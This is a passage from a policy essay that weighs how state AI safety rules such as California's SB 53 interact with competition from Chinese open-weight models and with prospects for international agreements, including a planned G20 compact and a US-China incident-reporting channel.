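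Customers can switch to foreign models more easily than developers can move abroad. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese open-weight models, according to a November 2026 report by two House committee chairs, as described by The Record. The models are cheap and easy to customize, and they work well. If safety rules delay American models or raise their prices, more customers may switch.

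SB 53 could in principle apply to a Chinese developer that makes a powerful model available in California. But the state would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American office or revenue. It also couldn't withdraw the model, because customers would have their own copies.

A law's effect on American developers' lead over Chinese developers depends on whether it delays releases or training. Suppose the best American models are six months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight models, and a law requires a six-week wait before each release. The lead among released models would shrink to about four and a half months, but it needn't shrink further, because companies can train their next models during the wait. Two six-week pauses in training each year would eliminate the whole lead in a little over two years if Chinese developers kept up their previous pace.

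These numbers are illustrative, and Chinese developers that learn from American models might slow down as well. But competition from abroad is a stronger argument against repeated training pauses than against testing or better security, which take far less time. Customers such as banks may even prefer a model that has passed an independent test.

### International coverage

Vaccine mandates spread without a treaty. Attwell and Hannah found little evidence that the four governments they studied were obeying an international body or learning from one another. Each government could protect its own children by raising vaccination coverage, whatever its neighbors did. A national AI law offers less protection, because a dangerous model developed abroad can harm people in any country.

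Britain hopes to reduce this gap in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a planned "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would be the most valuable part if they applied to every frontier developer. The plan has no published penalties so far, so a country could sign it and do little. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. That order could delay British legislation until the slowest country agrees.

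An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. In September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has announced any safety requirement for its developers as a result.

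The incident channel could still be useful, since each side has reason to warn the other about an agent attacking computers in both countries. A joint limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each government would want to inspect the other's data centers.

China may also regulate its developers for its own reasons, as governments did with vaccines. Its economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). If those standards required companies to test a model before publishing its weights, they would also protect the American businesses that download the weights.
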